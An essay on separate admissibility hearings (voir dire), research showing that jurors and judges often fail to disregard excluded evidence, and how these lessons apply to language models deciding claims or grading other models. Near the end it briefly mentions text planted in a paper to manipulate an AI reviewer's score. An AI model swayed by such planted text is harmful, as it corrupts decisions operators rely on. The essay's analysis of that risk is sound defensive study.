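# Excluding prejudicial material through a separate admissibility hearing, and whether it works for AI decision-makers

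## The separate admissibility hearing, and the AI systems it might be applied to

In courts that follow the English common law, a judge who has to decide whether the parties may use a disputed piece of evidence usually holds a separate hearing on that question, called a voir dire or a trial within a trial. (In the United States, "voir dire" usually means the questioning of possible jurors.) In a jury trial, the jurors stay out of the courtroom during the hearing, and if the judge excludes the evidence, they never learn what it was. A judge sitting without a jury hears the evidence, and after excluding it still decides the case. The law presumes that the judge has ignored the excluded evidence.

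A court can keep material out of a decision in two very different ways. Either the fact-finder, meaning whoever decides what happened, never sees the material, or the fact-finder sees it but must set it aside and decide only on the admitted record, which is everything the court has allowed in. The difference now matters outside courtrooms too, because organisations use AI systems to make some of their decisions. A language model that decides insurance claims or grades the work of other models may be given a file containing something that should not affect the outcome, such as a statement obtained by a threat or a note about the claimant's past. Whoever runs the system has to choose between removing the item and telling the model to ignore it.

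### A disputed confession, step by step

Suppose the police arrest a man for robbery, he confesses after some hours, and at his trial he says the detectives threatened him. His lawyer objects to the confession. *The Conduct and Management of a Voir Dire* (Blow and Coates, 2016), a set of notes by Tasmania's Chief Justice and Director of Public Prosecutions, advises defence counsel to tell the prosecutor about the objection in advance and ask that the opening speech leave the confession out. Otherwise the jury will know about the confession even if the judge later excludes it. Counsel also has to specify which evidence is in dispute and on what legal ground.

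In Canada, the hearing does not depend on the defence lawyer asking for it. In *R. v. Hodgson* (1998), which Riverview Legal Group's *Voir Dire (Criminal Law)* (2021) reproduces in part, the Supreme Court of Canada repeated that a trial judge must conduct the trial judicially "quite apart from lapses of counsel". In *R. v. Harper* (1980), the same court quashed a murder conviction because the trial court had held no voir dire on a statement the accused had allegedly made to a police officer.

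The jury leaves the courtroom for this hearing, unless it has not yet been sworn in. Tasmanian law lets the judge settle questions of admissibility after the accused has pleaded and before a jury is sworn in, which suits long hearings. The ruling still applies if the first trial collapses and a different judge takes the second. The voir dire counts as a separate proceeding, so a witness who has already begun testifying before the jury must take another oath before testifying in it.

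The witnesses talk about how the police got the confession and say little or nothing about the robbery. Criminal Notebook, an online reference on Canadian criminal law, suggests asking the officer, for example, who else was present and what anyone said before the recorder started. The accused may testify as well, and often he has little choice, since he was alone with the police and nobody else can contradict them. But he also has a right not to testify at his trial, and he would lose much of that right if the prosecution could use his voir dire answers there. The Privy Council in London addressed this problem in *Wong Kam-Ming v The Queen* (1978), an appeal from Hong Kong. Under that decision, an accused can testify about the circumstances of the confession and still stay silent on the question of guilt, and if the judge excludes the confession, the prosecution cannot introduce the voir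 dire testimony in its place. In Tasmania, the accused does not even have to answer if asked on the voir dire whether he committed the crime.

Then the judge rules on whether the confession is admissible. In Canada and Hong Kong, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused confessed voluntarily. The standard is lower in Tasmania, where whoever asserts a fact has to show that it is more likely than not. The jury then returns. If the judge has admitted the confession, the jurors hear it and decide for themselves whether to believe it. Otherwise, the trial goes on without it. The jurors may well guess that something happened while they were out, but they don't know what the confession said.

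### Why courts keep out informative evidence

The most general ground for keeping evidence, such as a confession, from the jury is unfair prejudice. In the test that Blow and Coates cite, this is the danger that jurors will give the evidence more weight than it deserves, or that it will inflame them or distract them from their task. Evidence isn't unfair just because it hurts the accused, since all good prosecution evidence does that. The usual example is an old conviction, which is weak evidence that a man committed this robbery but which jurors may treat as strong. The judge compares the danger with what the evidence properly proves. If the danger is greater, the evidence is excluded, and the verdict should be more accurate as a result. Prosecutors commonly reply that a suitable direction to the jury will neutralise the danger, and defence lawyers that it will not, so the question of whether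 people can discount something on request already comes up in the voir dire.

Courts exclude confessions for other reasons. One is that a forced confession may be false, because a person under threat may say whatever will end the threat. Grimaud (1970), in *Declercq v the Queen*, found this reason in an English judgment of 1856 and thought that it still lay behind the Canadian rule. Lord Hailsham, in *Wong Kam-Ming*, put it second, saying that the rule existed "perhaps mainly" because a civilised society cannot let the police ill-treat people in custody to make them talk. That reason covers true confessions as well as false ones. Judges in Tasmania apply a similar idea to all illegally obtained evidence, weighing how desirable it is to admit the evidence against how undesirable it is to admit evidence obtained in that way.

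A true confession that the police extracted by threats is probably the hardest evidence for a fact-finder to set aside, because using it would lead to the right answer. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jackson v. Denno* (1964), Justice White wrote of a "natural and potent pressure" on jurors to find such a confession voluntary, since they believe a guilty defendant would otherwise go free.

### When the judge also decides guilt

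Many criminal trials have no jury. In Canada, two rules govern what happens to voir dire evidence in these trials, and general summaries of the law sometimes merge them.

*Erven v. The Queen*, a 1979 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, stands for the rule that what a witness says on the voir dire is not evidence at the trial. Because the voir dire decides admissibility, not guilt, a judge cannot convict on testimony given only there. The same Court had applied the rule two years earlier in *Gauthier*. Poelman (2026) explains the reason for it in *R v Aitkens*, an Alberta judgment on a company director's appeal against securities convictions. An accused may be content to let some evidence in on the voir dire, or to let it in loosely, when doing so at the trial would be against his interests. A judge must also decide the voir dire only on voir dire evidence. The parties can agree to relax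 the rule in either direction.

A judge could follow that rule exactly, citing only trial evidence in the written reasons, and still think worse of the accused because of something that came out on the voir dire. Courts address this possibility with the presumption of disregard, the legal assumption that a judge who heard excluded material did not rely on it.

In *R. v. Valle-Quintero* (2021), the trial judge had presided over the accused's bail review shortly before being assigned the trial, and the accused argued that this, among other things, gave an appearance of bias. The Court of Appeal for Ontario said that neither presiding over a bail review nor seeing a criminal record disqualifies a judge, because judges are "expected and able to disabuse themselves" of prejudicial evidence. A court can impose the duty implied by "expected", but "able" is a claim about human psychology, which researchers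 have tested in experiments on judges. The Court's only support for that claim was that judges do this regularly, for example in voir dires. The Court called the underlying presumption of impartiality strong but left some room for an accused to displace it, and found that Valle-Quintero had not done so.

Two older cases show how much a judge may have to disregard under the presumption. In *DeClercq* (1968), a judge sitting without a jury tried a man for indecently assaulting an eleven-year-old girl. The defence challenged the man's confession to the police, and when he testified on the voir dire, the judge asked him whether the statement was true. Defence counsel objected that its truth was not material at that stage. The judge overruled the objection, and the accused answered that the statement was correct except for a few details. The judge who would decide guilt had therefore heard the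 accused admit it in open court, during a hearing held to decide whether his earlier confession could be used.

The Supreme Court of Canada let the result stand by six votes to three. Chief Justice Cartwright accepted that the issue on a voir dire is whether the confession was voluntary, not whether it is true. But he reasoned that if the accused maintains that the confession is untrue, that may have some logical bearing on whether it was voluntary, and that asking whether it was true could also be relevant to the accused's credibility. He still thought the trial judge should not have asked the question, but he considered this a mistaken use of discretion, which the Court could not correct because it could hear only questions of law.

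Grimaud, then a law student, rejected the credibility argument by considering both answers the accused might give. If he says the confession is false, real threats may have made him say something untrue, or he may be lying about both the crime and the threats. If he says it is true, he may have confessed freely and later regretted it, or his candor in making so damaging an admission may be a reason to believe him about the threats too. Neither answer helps the judge decide whether the confession was voluntary. But saying it is true gives the judge good reason to think him guilty, and Grimaud expected that a judge who knows a confession to be true will nearly always find some way to call it voluntary. This argument rests on plausibility and has no data behind it, but it identifies an easily missed problem, which is that the disputed material can influence the ruling on admissibility, before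 there is any question of ignoring it afterwards.

Grimaud also noticed that the rule came from jury trials. The Ontario Court of Appeal had felt bound by precedent that allowed the question, but in those English and Ontario cases the judge who heard the answer on the voir dire did not decide guilt and had not asked the question. *DeClercq* extended the rule to a trial in which the fact-finder asked the question.

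*DeClercq* is still law. In *Wong Kam-Ming*, the Privy Council rejected the English case behind it, but the Court of Appeal for Ontario held in *R. v. Richards* (2017) that *DeClercq* binds lower courts until the Supreme Court of Canada says otherwise. According to O'Connell's *Voluntariness*, a lawyer's note on the decision, the Court of Appeal addressed the concern about self-incrimination partly by observing that answers on the voir dire are not evidence at the trial. This is the *Erven* rule, which only keeps the answers out of the trial record. If a judge sitting alone remembers an answer, the accused must rely on the presumption that the judge will disregard it.

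*R. v. Zaim* (1977), an Alberta Supreme Court decision, arose from a speeding trial in which the judge was unusually frank. On the voir dire, Zaim disclosed what he had told the police, which amounted to an admission, and the judge indicated that, as far as the court was concerned, this made him "automatically guilty". Later the judge gave an assurance that he was able to put the admission out of his thinking if he had to, then ruled the statement admissible without hearing counsel on the point. Zaim applied for an order of prohibition to stop the judge from continuing with the trial, but the higher court refused. It considered the remark alongside everything else the judge had said, including signs that he knew his duty, and saw no injustice in letting the trial go on. The failure to hear counsel was at most a procedural error, perhaps grounds for an appeal. Because the judge admitted the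 statement, he never had to disregard it, so the case does not show whether he could have.

### Hearing the evidence once

Two hearings take time, and when one judge presides over both, witnesses may have to repeat their testimony to the same judge. Canadian courts therefore allow a blended voir dire if the parties consent, in which witnesses testify once about both the disputed evidence and the offence. If the judge admits the disputed evidence, it counts at the trial without being repeated. If not, the judge must disregard it and decide the case on the remaining evidence.

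The judge must also keep the burdens of proof separate. An accused who claims the police breached his constitutional rights must prove it on the balance of probabilities, while the Crown must prove guilt, and the voluntariness of any confession, beyond reasonable doubt. In a blended hearing, the same testimony from a few witnesses may be used to decide all of these issues.

The consent can be tacit. In *Aitkens*, the trial judge held a voir dire on some banking records while also hearing trial evidence. He ruled the records admissible and said he expected the Crown to apply to enter them at the trial. When the Crown did so about two weeks later, defence counsel said nothing. Poelman held that this silence amounted to consent, since this was the usual procedure. Parties who agree to a shortcut may also find it hard to withdraw their agreement. Hill, in *Court of Appeal dismissal cautionary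 tale for defence*, describes a 2024 Alberta appeal, *R. v. Singh*, in which the defence had made admissions that let in evidence from a blended voir dire. The court warned that the Crown is entitled not to face an ambush on appeal by someone trying to retract their admissions.

Hong Kong also uses a variant of the separate hearing, called the alternative procedure. CLIC's public guide, *What are Voir Dire and Alternative Procedure?*, explains that the prosecution witnesses testify and are cross-examined on guilt and admissibility together, and the court rules on admissibility at the end of the prosecution's case, before the defence presents its own. Whether a court hides the evidence from the fact-finder or trusts the fact-finder to disregard it depends on who the fact-finder is. In the Court of First Instance, where juries sit, the judge would normally hold an ordinary voir dire before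 choosing the jury, so that people without legal training cannot be influenced by evidence that turns out to be inadmissible. The Magistrates' Courts and the District Court often use the alternative procedure, which CLIC justifies in a single sentence, saying that someone who judges for a living can put such evidence "out of his or her mind".

Some practitioners would rather not rely on that ability. Criminal CPD's *The Voir Dire*, a guide for defence lawyers in New South Wales, reports that magistrates commonly resist a separate hearing because they have a busy list and believe they can hear everything, isolate the disputed part at the end and rule on it then. The guide calls this course "fraught with danger" because leaving the disputed evidence in with the rest confuses the issue the magistrate has to decide. It also objects that the accused has to choose which witnesses to challenge,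 and how, without knowing what the evidence against her is. This would be a problem even if the magistrate could perfectly disregard any evidence later excluded.

### American law on juries and judges

The United States Supreme Court has been sceptical that juries can disregard inadmissible evidence, but has trusted judges to do so. In June 1960 Nathan Jackson robbed a Brooklyn hotel and killed a policeman in a gunfight in which he was shot twice himself. In hospital, after losing about half a litre of blood and just after being given the painkiller demerol and another drug, scopolamine, he told a prosecutor that he had fired first. This admission was very important to the charge of first-degree murder. Under New York's procedure, the judge could exclude a confession only if it was involuntary on any fair view of the facts. Otherwise the jury heard the confession, the circumstances in which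 it was made and the rest of the evidence, and the judge told them to disregard the confession entirely if they found it involuntary. The jury convicted Jackson and the court sentenced him to death.

In *Jackson v. Denno* the Supreme Court held that this procedure was unconstitutional. If the jurors found the confession voluntary, they might have disbelieved Jackson's account of the hospital because the evidence of guilt had already convinced them that he did it. If they found it involuntary, it was still "solidly implanted in the jury's mind", and they might have unknowingly relied on it to settle doubts about the other evidence. Nobody could tell which had happened, since a jury returns only a general verdict. The Court conceded that it is difficult, if not impossible, to prove that such a confession influenced a verdict, but it considered the risk sufficient and did not require Jackson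 to prove it.

The Court held that Jackson was entitled to a separate hearing, before someone other than the jury that tried him, on whether his confession was voluntary. He would get a new trial only if it was found involuntary. The Court accepted the "orthodox" rule, under which the judge alone decides whether a confession is voluntary. It also accepted the Massachusetts practice, under which jurors may reconsider the question but hear only confessions that a judge has already found voluntary.

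In *Harris v. Rivera* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case in which a New York judge, sitting without a jury, had convicted Jose Rivera and his wife of robbery but acquitted the friend who was with them, although the testimony seemed to implicate all three or none. A federal appeals court suspected that the judge might have relied on something improper, possibly damaging information from outside the record, and wanted an explanation. The Supreme Court agreed that this possibility could not be denied but ruled that the judge did not have to explain. It said that judges in such trials "routinely hear inadmissible evidence that they are presumed to ignore". Judges also tell juries what not to consider, the Court reasoned, and "surely we must presume that they follow their own instructions".

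In *Jackson*, the Court forbade a procedure because of an influence on the jury that nobody could prove. In *Harris*, where the fact-finder was a judge, it left the verdict alone because nobody could prove an influence. The cases are not exact opposites, since *Harris* concerned inconsistent verdicts rather than excluded evidence. But the Court cited no evidence that judges are better than jurors at disregarding information.

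The American presumption is rebutted when the judge records relying on inadmissible evidence. In *Moore v. United States* (1976), a judge sitting alone found that Moore was the tenant of an apartment where the police had seized heroin, and expressly based the finding on what an unnamed informant had told them. The U.S. Supreme Court could easily identify the error because it was in the findings. If a judge relies on the same hearsay but gives no reasons, an appeal court has no way to see the error.

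### Language models as fact-finders

A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that store what the model learned in training, and ordinary use does not change them. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces an answer, including the operator's instructions, the case documents, the earlier conversation, and whatever the model has written so far. The model retains nothing from the context after a request ends unless other software saves it and puts it back in later.

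The operator of an AI system can have one call read a disputed document and rule on it, then have a fresh call decide the case from the admitted record alone. A fresh call is a new request whose context carries nothing over from earlier requests. Both calls can run on the same weights, which gives the operator an option that no court has with a human judge. This procedure resembles the trial in which the jury leaves the room. If the operator instead leaves the document in a single context and adds an instruction to disregard it, the model is in roughly the position of the judge in *DeClercq*.

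Language models grade answers as well as decide claims. A model grader is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two, often judging another model's work. Research papers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Like a magistrate, a grader can see material that is meant to be excluded from its decision. Its context might include the name of the company whose model wrote the answer, or a remark that an expert has already approved it, even though the operator wants the score to reflect only the answer.

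## How well jurors and judges disregard what they have heard

Courts doubt that jurors can disregard evidence they have heard, but presume that judges can. Psychologists have tested jurors on this since the 1950s, and have tested judges much less often. Their results provide a baseline for deciding whether an AI system disregards excluded material well enough, since the people it might replace also do this imperfectly.

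Most of the experiments use mock jurors, volunteers who read or listen to a short invented trial and say how they would vote. One group never encounters the disputed evidence, and another is given it with an instruction to disregard it. If the two groups convict at different rates, the evidence has influenced the verdicts.

### Mock jurors and a wiretap

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) reports one of the clearest of these experiments, which the psychologists Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers ran in 1997. College students read a summary of the case against a man charged with murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. The evidence was weak, and 24% of the students who read only this summary found him guilty. A second group also read about a recorded phone call in which the man made incriminating statements to a friend. The judge admitted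 the recording over the defence's objection, and 79% of this group found him guilty.

Two more groups read about the same call, but the judge upheld the objection and told them to disregard the call. One group learned that the police had recorded it illegally, without a warrant, and 55% of those students convicted. The other group learned that nobody could make out what was said on the tape, and 24% convicted, the same rate as when there was no recording.

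The recording therefore added 55 percentage points to the conviction rate. An instruction to disregard it because there was no warrant removed 24 of those points, and an instruction to disregard it because the sound was bad removed all of them. The second result may not show that students obeyed the instruction, because a person who learns that a tape is unintelligible will probably give it little weight anyway. The students who heard about the warrant still had good reason to believe what was on the tape, and they had to decide as if they didn't know it. Jurors and judges have to do the same when a true confession is excluded because of how the police obtained it.

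Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt found a similar effect in 1994 with gossip instead of evidence. Their students heard someone speak badly of a teaching assistant and later rated the assistant's niceness from one to ten. The average rating was 9.33 among students who had heard nothing bad and 6.58 among those who had heard the gossip. When the speaker added that she probably shouldn't have said it, the average was 6.71. When the speaker said she had been thinking of someone else, it rose to 8.09, still below 9.33, which suggests that people do not always fully discard information even when they know it is false.

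### What the pooled studies show

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) is a meta-analysis that pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts in the direction its content suggested, and an instruction to ignore it did not effectively eliminate the shift. Evidence that one side contested and the judge then admitted also had a significant effect, which the researchers attributed to the attention the dispute drew to it.

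The law professor David Sklansky quotes their more detailed conclusions in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013). Inadmissible evidence still had a small but "quite robust" effect after jurors were told to disregard it. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, more of this effect remained if the judge gave no reason for excluding it or said it had been obtained illegally than if the judge called it unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant. The wiretap experiment's result therefore fits a wider pattern. The effect was also smaller when jurors received a general reminder at the end of the trial and, in the four tests of deliberation, when they deliberated.

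Individual experiments disagree much more than this average suggests. In a University of Chicago study from 1959, thirty mock juries heard the case of a woman who was injured when the car she was riding in collided with another driver's. Juries awarded her an average of $33,000 when they learned that the other driver had no insurance, and $37,000 when they learned he was insured. The average was $46,000 when they heard about the insurance, an objection to it and an instruction to disregard it. The experimenter thought the objection and instruction had drawn attention to the insurance. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard*, a later paper on objections that backfire, similarly suggests that an objection shows jurors that a lawyer is worried about the testimony. However, Kerri Pickel found in 1995 that mock jurors did disregard a previous conviction, but only when the judge did not explain the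 law behind the ruling. That result is hard to reconcile with the advice to give reasons, unless jurors react differently to a technical reason than to one about reliability.

The content of the evidence matters as well. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), in *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence*, ran two experiments in which jurors ignored neutral items but not unusual ones. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, gave 1,432 Americans a deliberately ambiguous theft case. They expected a previous conviction to make the defendant look guilty and planned to study how to correct for it, but repeated attempts found no significant effect. When they tried an unauthorised wiretap instead, it had a strong effect immediately.

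Engel and colleagues also tested four ways to help people disregard the evidence. The first was a plain instruction to ignore it. The second encouraged participants to neutralise its influence and acknowledged that this would be difficult. The third explained why a fair trial required them to disregard it. The fourth offered a bonus for reaching the same decision as most of the people who had never been exposed to it. No court could offer such a bonus, but it gave participants a selfish reason to decide as if they had not heard the evidence. The interventions had some effect but did not neutralise the bias. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025), which tested other interventions drawn from psychology, reports only "early promise".

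### Experiments on sitting judges

Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos ran the only experiment on judges before 2005. In 1994 they gave judges and jury-eligible adults a civil case in which the defendant had taken safety measures after the accident. The judges knew that a colleague previously assigned to the case had ruled this evidence inadmissible. The evidence still influenced them about as much as it influenced the laypeople.

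Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, and his colleagues recruited 265 judges at five judicial education conferences. Each judge answered a questionnaire with several short cases. For each case, some judges read a version that included the inadmissible information and others read a version without it, and both groups decided the same question.

**Settlement demands.** Judges answered a questionnaire about a 31-year-old teacher who lost his right arm when a delivery company's truck hit him. The company admitted fault, so the judges only had to set the damages. In the scenario, they had also presided over failed settlement talks just before the trial, and some read how much the teacher had demanded there. The questionnaire reminded them that settlement discussions are not admissible. On average, judges who saw a demand for $175,000 awarded $612,000, while those who saw no figure awarded nearly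 $1.4 million. In a second comparison, judges who saw a demand for $10 million awarded an average of $2.21 million, while those who saw no figure awarded $808,000.

The averages are noisy. They differed by almost $600,000 between the two groups that saw no figure, even though those groups had read almost the same case. But the medians moved in the same directions as the averages, falling from $600,000 to $500,000 with the low demand and rising from $700,000 to $1 million with the high one. Psychologists call this anchoring. People estimating an uncertain number start from any number at hand and do not move far enough away from it.

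Judges were given a case in which a consultant named Jones claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit over breakfast. The studio's owner was in a coma, and a waitress thought she had overheard the owner and Jones discussing the credit. Among judges who knew only this, 56% ruled for Jones. Other judges first listened in private to a tape of Jones talking to his lawyer, to decide whether the studio could obtain it. On the tape, Jones admitted that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Among the judges who ruled that the tape was privileged and so could not be used, 29% found for Jones. Some judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from such a case.

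**A complainant's sexual history.** Judges read about a student who accused a man of sexually assaulting her at a fraternity party. He said that she had consented, and 49% of the judges convicted him. Other judges also read that he wanted to call witnesses to say that she was promiscuous and liked rough sex with strangers after drinking. Most of them excluded this testimony under Arizona's rape-shield law, which keeps a complainant's sexual past out of the trial. Of those who excluded it, only 20% convicted. The researchers concede that the testimony closely matched the facts in dispute. A more ordinary sexual history might have had less effect.

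**An old conviction.** In one experiment, judges decided how much to award a mechanic for pain and suffering after a defective lawnmower or snowblower ruined his arm. Some judges learned that he had gone to prison years earlier for swindling elderly people out of their savings. Those who excluded the conviction awarded $685,000 on average, 12% less than the $778,000 average among judges who never heard of it. This is the weakest of the positive results, and the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The conviction may have made the judges doubt what he said about his pain, or they may simply have disliked him. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

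In an experiment, federal judges sentenced a drug offender who had helped prosecutors in return for a promise that they would not use what he told them against him. In one version of the case, the prosecutors broke the promise and told the judge that he had helped make methamphetamine and that his cousin's 15-year-old girlfriend used to try out the batches. Thirteen of the fifteen judges who read this version refused the prosecution's request for a longer sentencing range. These thirteen could still choose a sentence from 78 to 97 months, and only six chose the minimum. Their average was 85.9 months. Of the thirteen judges who had not seen the information, twelve gave exactly 78 months and one went lower. The judges enforced the promise when they ruled explicitly on the range, but the information still affected the sentences they chose within it.

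**The fruits of a search.** In this case the judges did manage to disregard what they had learned. A police officer in a car park smelled what he thought was burnt methamphetamine coming from a BMW, and saw eye drops, a map and some empty beer cans inside. Half of the judges decided whether to grant a warrant to search the boot, and 24% said they would. The other half learned that the officer had already searched it and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used in a very recent killing. They decided whether he had had probable cause, meaning good enough grounds before he looked, and 28% said he had. The difference was not statistically significant. With this many judges, the experiment would probably have detected a gap of 30 percentage points, like those in the contract and sexual assault cases, but had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a gap of ten.

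The judges also ignored a confession that police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. This is surprising, given that in *Jackson v. Denno* the U.S. Supreme Court considered confessions too dangerous to rely on a jury to disregard them. Wistrich and colleagues point out that both successes directly involved constitutional rights. Perhaps judges try harder when they think the right behind the rule is important. Another possible explanation for the search result is that the judge could answer by listing what the officer knew at the time, whereas setting damages or deciding whom to believe depends on an overall impression. But that does not obviously explain the result with the confession.

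### Whether it helps to make the ruling oneself

Wistrich and colleagues suspected that the 1994 study had exaggerated the problem, since another judge had made the ruling in that study. People sometimes resist an instruction because it comes from someone else. In four of Wistrich and colleagues' own cases, the judges decided for themselves whether to exclude the information. If making the ruling themselves protected the judges from being influenced by the information, they should have reached much the same decisions as judges who had never seen it.

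The judges did not disregard the material they had excluded. In the contract dispute, 29% of the judges who excluded the tape found for Jones, close to the 25% among judges who let the studio have it and well below the 56% among judges who never heard it. In the sexual assault case, 20% of the judges who excluded the testimony convicted, compared with 8% of those who admitted it. That difference could easily be chance, because only thirteen judges admitted the testimony.

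One weakness in this comparison is that the judges themselves chose whether to exclude or admit the evidence. But a judge who excludes a woman's sexual history probably considers it less relevant than one who admits it, and so should be more willing than average to convict. That makes the 20% conviction rate among judges who excluded it harder to attribute to self-selection. The study shows that making the ruling oneself is not enough to ensure that a judge disregards the evidence. It cannot show whether doing so helps a little, because it had no group in which another judge made the ruling in the same case.

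### Why people fail to disregard

The simplest explanation for why jurors fail to disregard evidence is that they don't want to. A juror who believes that a man is guilty may not think a missing warrant is a good reason to acquit him. An order to ignore the evidence can make this worse by leading jurors to pay more attention to it. Psychologists call this effect reactance, the tendency of people to try to restore their freedom to choose when they feel that someone is limiting it. Judges should be less prone to this, since they know what the exclusionary rules are for and apply them regularly.

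Even people who are willing to disregard something may find it hard. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, students who were trying not to think of a white bear reported thinking of one more than once a minute. To check that they are not thinking about something, people have to keep it in mind. Sklansky objects that this is about forgetting, while jurors only have to leave the evidence out of their reasoning, and that someone can remember a fact without relying on it.

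A more serious difficulty is that the evidence may already have changed how jurors and judges interpret the rest of the case. According to the "story model" of the psychologists Reid Hastie and Nancy Pennington, jurors build a story that accounts for the evidence and then interpret each item in light of that story, rather than adding up items one by one. In the sexual assault case, a medical examination had found bruises on the complainant's thighs. A judge who has heard that she liked rough sex can exclude that testimony, never think of it again, and still find the bruises less convincing. The judge would cite only admitted evidence and would not notice the influence of the excluded testimony.

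People can also keep believing an explanation they invented after learning that what it explained was false. Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then told some they had done well and others that they had done badly. Later they revealed that all of the notes were fake and the scores meaningless. Students who had received good scores still expected to do better at a real version of the task than those who had received bad ones. One had explained her good score by her liking for Sylvia Plath's poetry.

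Sklansky does not think that the story model makes disregarding evidence impossible. Jurors revise their stories throughout a trial as new evidence comes in, and he sees no reason in principle why they could not also do so when the judge excludes something. This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody can disregard evidence, but learning that a recording was illegal, unlike hearing new testimony, gives jurors no new information about what happened with which to revise their stories.

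A related problem is hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. In 1989, Jonathan Casper and colleagues found signs of this in mock jurors, whose decisions in search-and-seizure cases depended partly on what the police had discovered. Wistrich and colleagues had found in earlier work that judges who knew the outcome of an appeal also overestimated how predictable it had been. The BMW result therefore shows only that judges can resist the bias on a particular legal question.

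Some people also overcorrect. In several of the experiments that Wistrich and colleagues review, mock jurors who were told to disregard inadmissible evidence they had heard treated the objecting party more favourably than jurors who had never heard it. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence*, an older summary of research for trial lawyers, describes jurors who try so hard to ignore evidence that they lean towards the defendant. This is still a leak, because the excluded material has changed the decision. If some jurors correct too much and others too little, the average conviction rate may look normal even though the evidence has changed many individual verdicts.

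### Sklansky's defence of instructions

Sklansky disagrees with the common claim among American lawyers that instructions to disregard evidence don't work but courts have to pretend they do. He lists 33 published studies of mock jurors, in which instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired, and argues that many of the failures came from how researchers designed the experiments.

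Some experiments tested poor instructions. In one, the judge told jurors to use a defendant's previous conviction only to help determine who had robbed the bank, the very question it was likely to prejudice. Most experiments left out deliberation, in which jurors have to reason aloud and can remind one another what they must not use. Several researchers treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that an instruction had done nothing. Later authors have also misreported favourable results. In a study at the London School of Economics, an instruction completely removed the effect of a previous conviction in both a rape case and a theft case, but other scholars have described it as working in only one of them, or not at all.

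Sklansky's most important criticism is that some experiments compare jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction only with jurors who heard neither. He likens this to testing a drug by comparing patients who took it with people who were never ill, which shows whether the drug is a perfect cure but not whether it helps. Testing whether the instruction helps requires a group that heard the evidence without the instruction.

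He is right about what each comparison can show, but the stricter one is appropriate for judges sitting alone. The presumption of disregard is that the judge did not rely on the excluded evidence at all, so the test is to compare the judge with someone who never heard it. Judges failed this test in most of the cases Wistrich and colleagues used. Their experiments provide less evidence of how much worse the judges would have done if they had been free to use the information.

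Whether partial success is enough also depends on the rule's purpose. If a court excludes evidence because jurors would overrate it, an instruction that makes them rely on it less may bring the verdict closer to the truth. If the court excludes evidence to discourage the police from investigating illegally, Sklansky argues, making that evidence much less useful to them may be enough. But this does not help a defendant whom the jury convicts because of the evidence's remaining influence. In the wiretap experiment, the instruction about the missing warrant removed less than half of the recording's effect.

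Mock trials have limits because their verdicts don't send anyone to prison, but Sklansky reports that comparisons of real and mock jurors have found no major, consistent differences in how they reason. The judges' questionnaires are probably less realistic than mock trials, because a judge in a real trial would know far more about the case and might try harder to follow the rules. But Wistrich and colleagues note that a real trial would also give the judge a stronger motive to reach the right result, which in the contract case meant stopping a man from winning a claim he knew to be false.

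Researchers who watched video recordings of real juries deliberating in fifty Arizona civil trials found that instructions about insurance seemed only partly effective. Jurors also speculated about insurance in cases where nobody had mentioned it, so excluding a subject from the trial does not always stop jurors from discussing it.

Deliberation seems to help jurors follow instructions, though at least one older study found the opposite. In an experiment by Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer, jurors who deliberated appeared to disregard a police officer's inadmissible testimony completely, while those who decided alone only partly disregarded it. Deliberation changed how the jurors voted but not what they privately believed. Most trial judges have no colleagues to deliberate with. Wistrich and colleagues recommend that a judge who has supervised settlement talks should not decide the same case.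 They also favour jury trials over trials by a judge alone, because a judge can keep inadmissible information from a jury but has to see it to rule on it.

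## The routes by which excluded material can reach an AI system's decision

A judge who excludes a confession still remembers it, and in most of the experiments on judges such memories affected the decision. We cannot know what the same judge would have decided without hearing the confession. An operator can often measure the effect of disputed text on a language model by running the model on the same case many times, with and without the text, and counting the decisions. It is therefore worth defining exactly what it would mean for excluded material to have no effect.

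### What separation requires

Call the admitted record E, the excluded material X and the decision D. The decision is separate from the excluded material when

P(D | E, X) = P(D | E) for every X.

The left side is the probability of a given decision when the fact-finder has both the record and the excluded material. The right side is its probability when the fact-finder has only the record. Suppose an insurer's model reads a claim form, some photographs and a repair bill, and refuses the claim in 30% of runs. Separation requires the same refusal rate when the file also contains a note about the claimant's old fraud conviction, or a note that she once handed in a lost wallet. If the model overcorrects, as some mock jurors did, and refuses in only 20% of runs when the file mentions the conviction, that is also a leak.

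A model can satisfy the equation and still decide wrongly, for example by refusing every claim. The equation applies to each case separately, which makes it stricter than some of the tests that researchers use. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) defines independence for model graders as an equal average score whether or not the grader sees the score from an earlier round. Unequal averages prove a leak, but the averages can be equal despite a leak if increases in some scores offset decreases in others.

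Computer security has an older version of the same idea, called noninterference. *AgentSecBench* (2026) describes it as the question of whether changing a protected input can affect an observable output. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) applies a similar requirement to decisions such as the score an AI reviewer gives a paper, which must depend only on content relevant to the task and not on irrelevant text planted to manipulate the reviewer. Courts ask for more, because they also exclude relevant material. A true confession is highly relevant to guilt, so a model that is good at ignoring irrelevant text may still use a confession that has been excluded.

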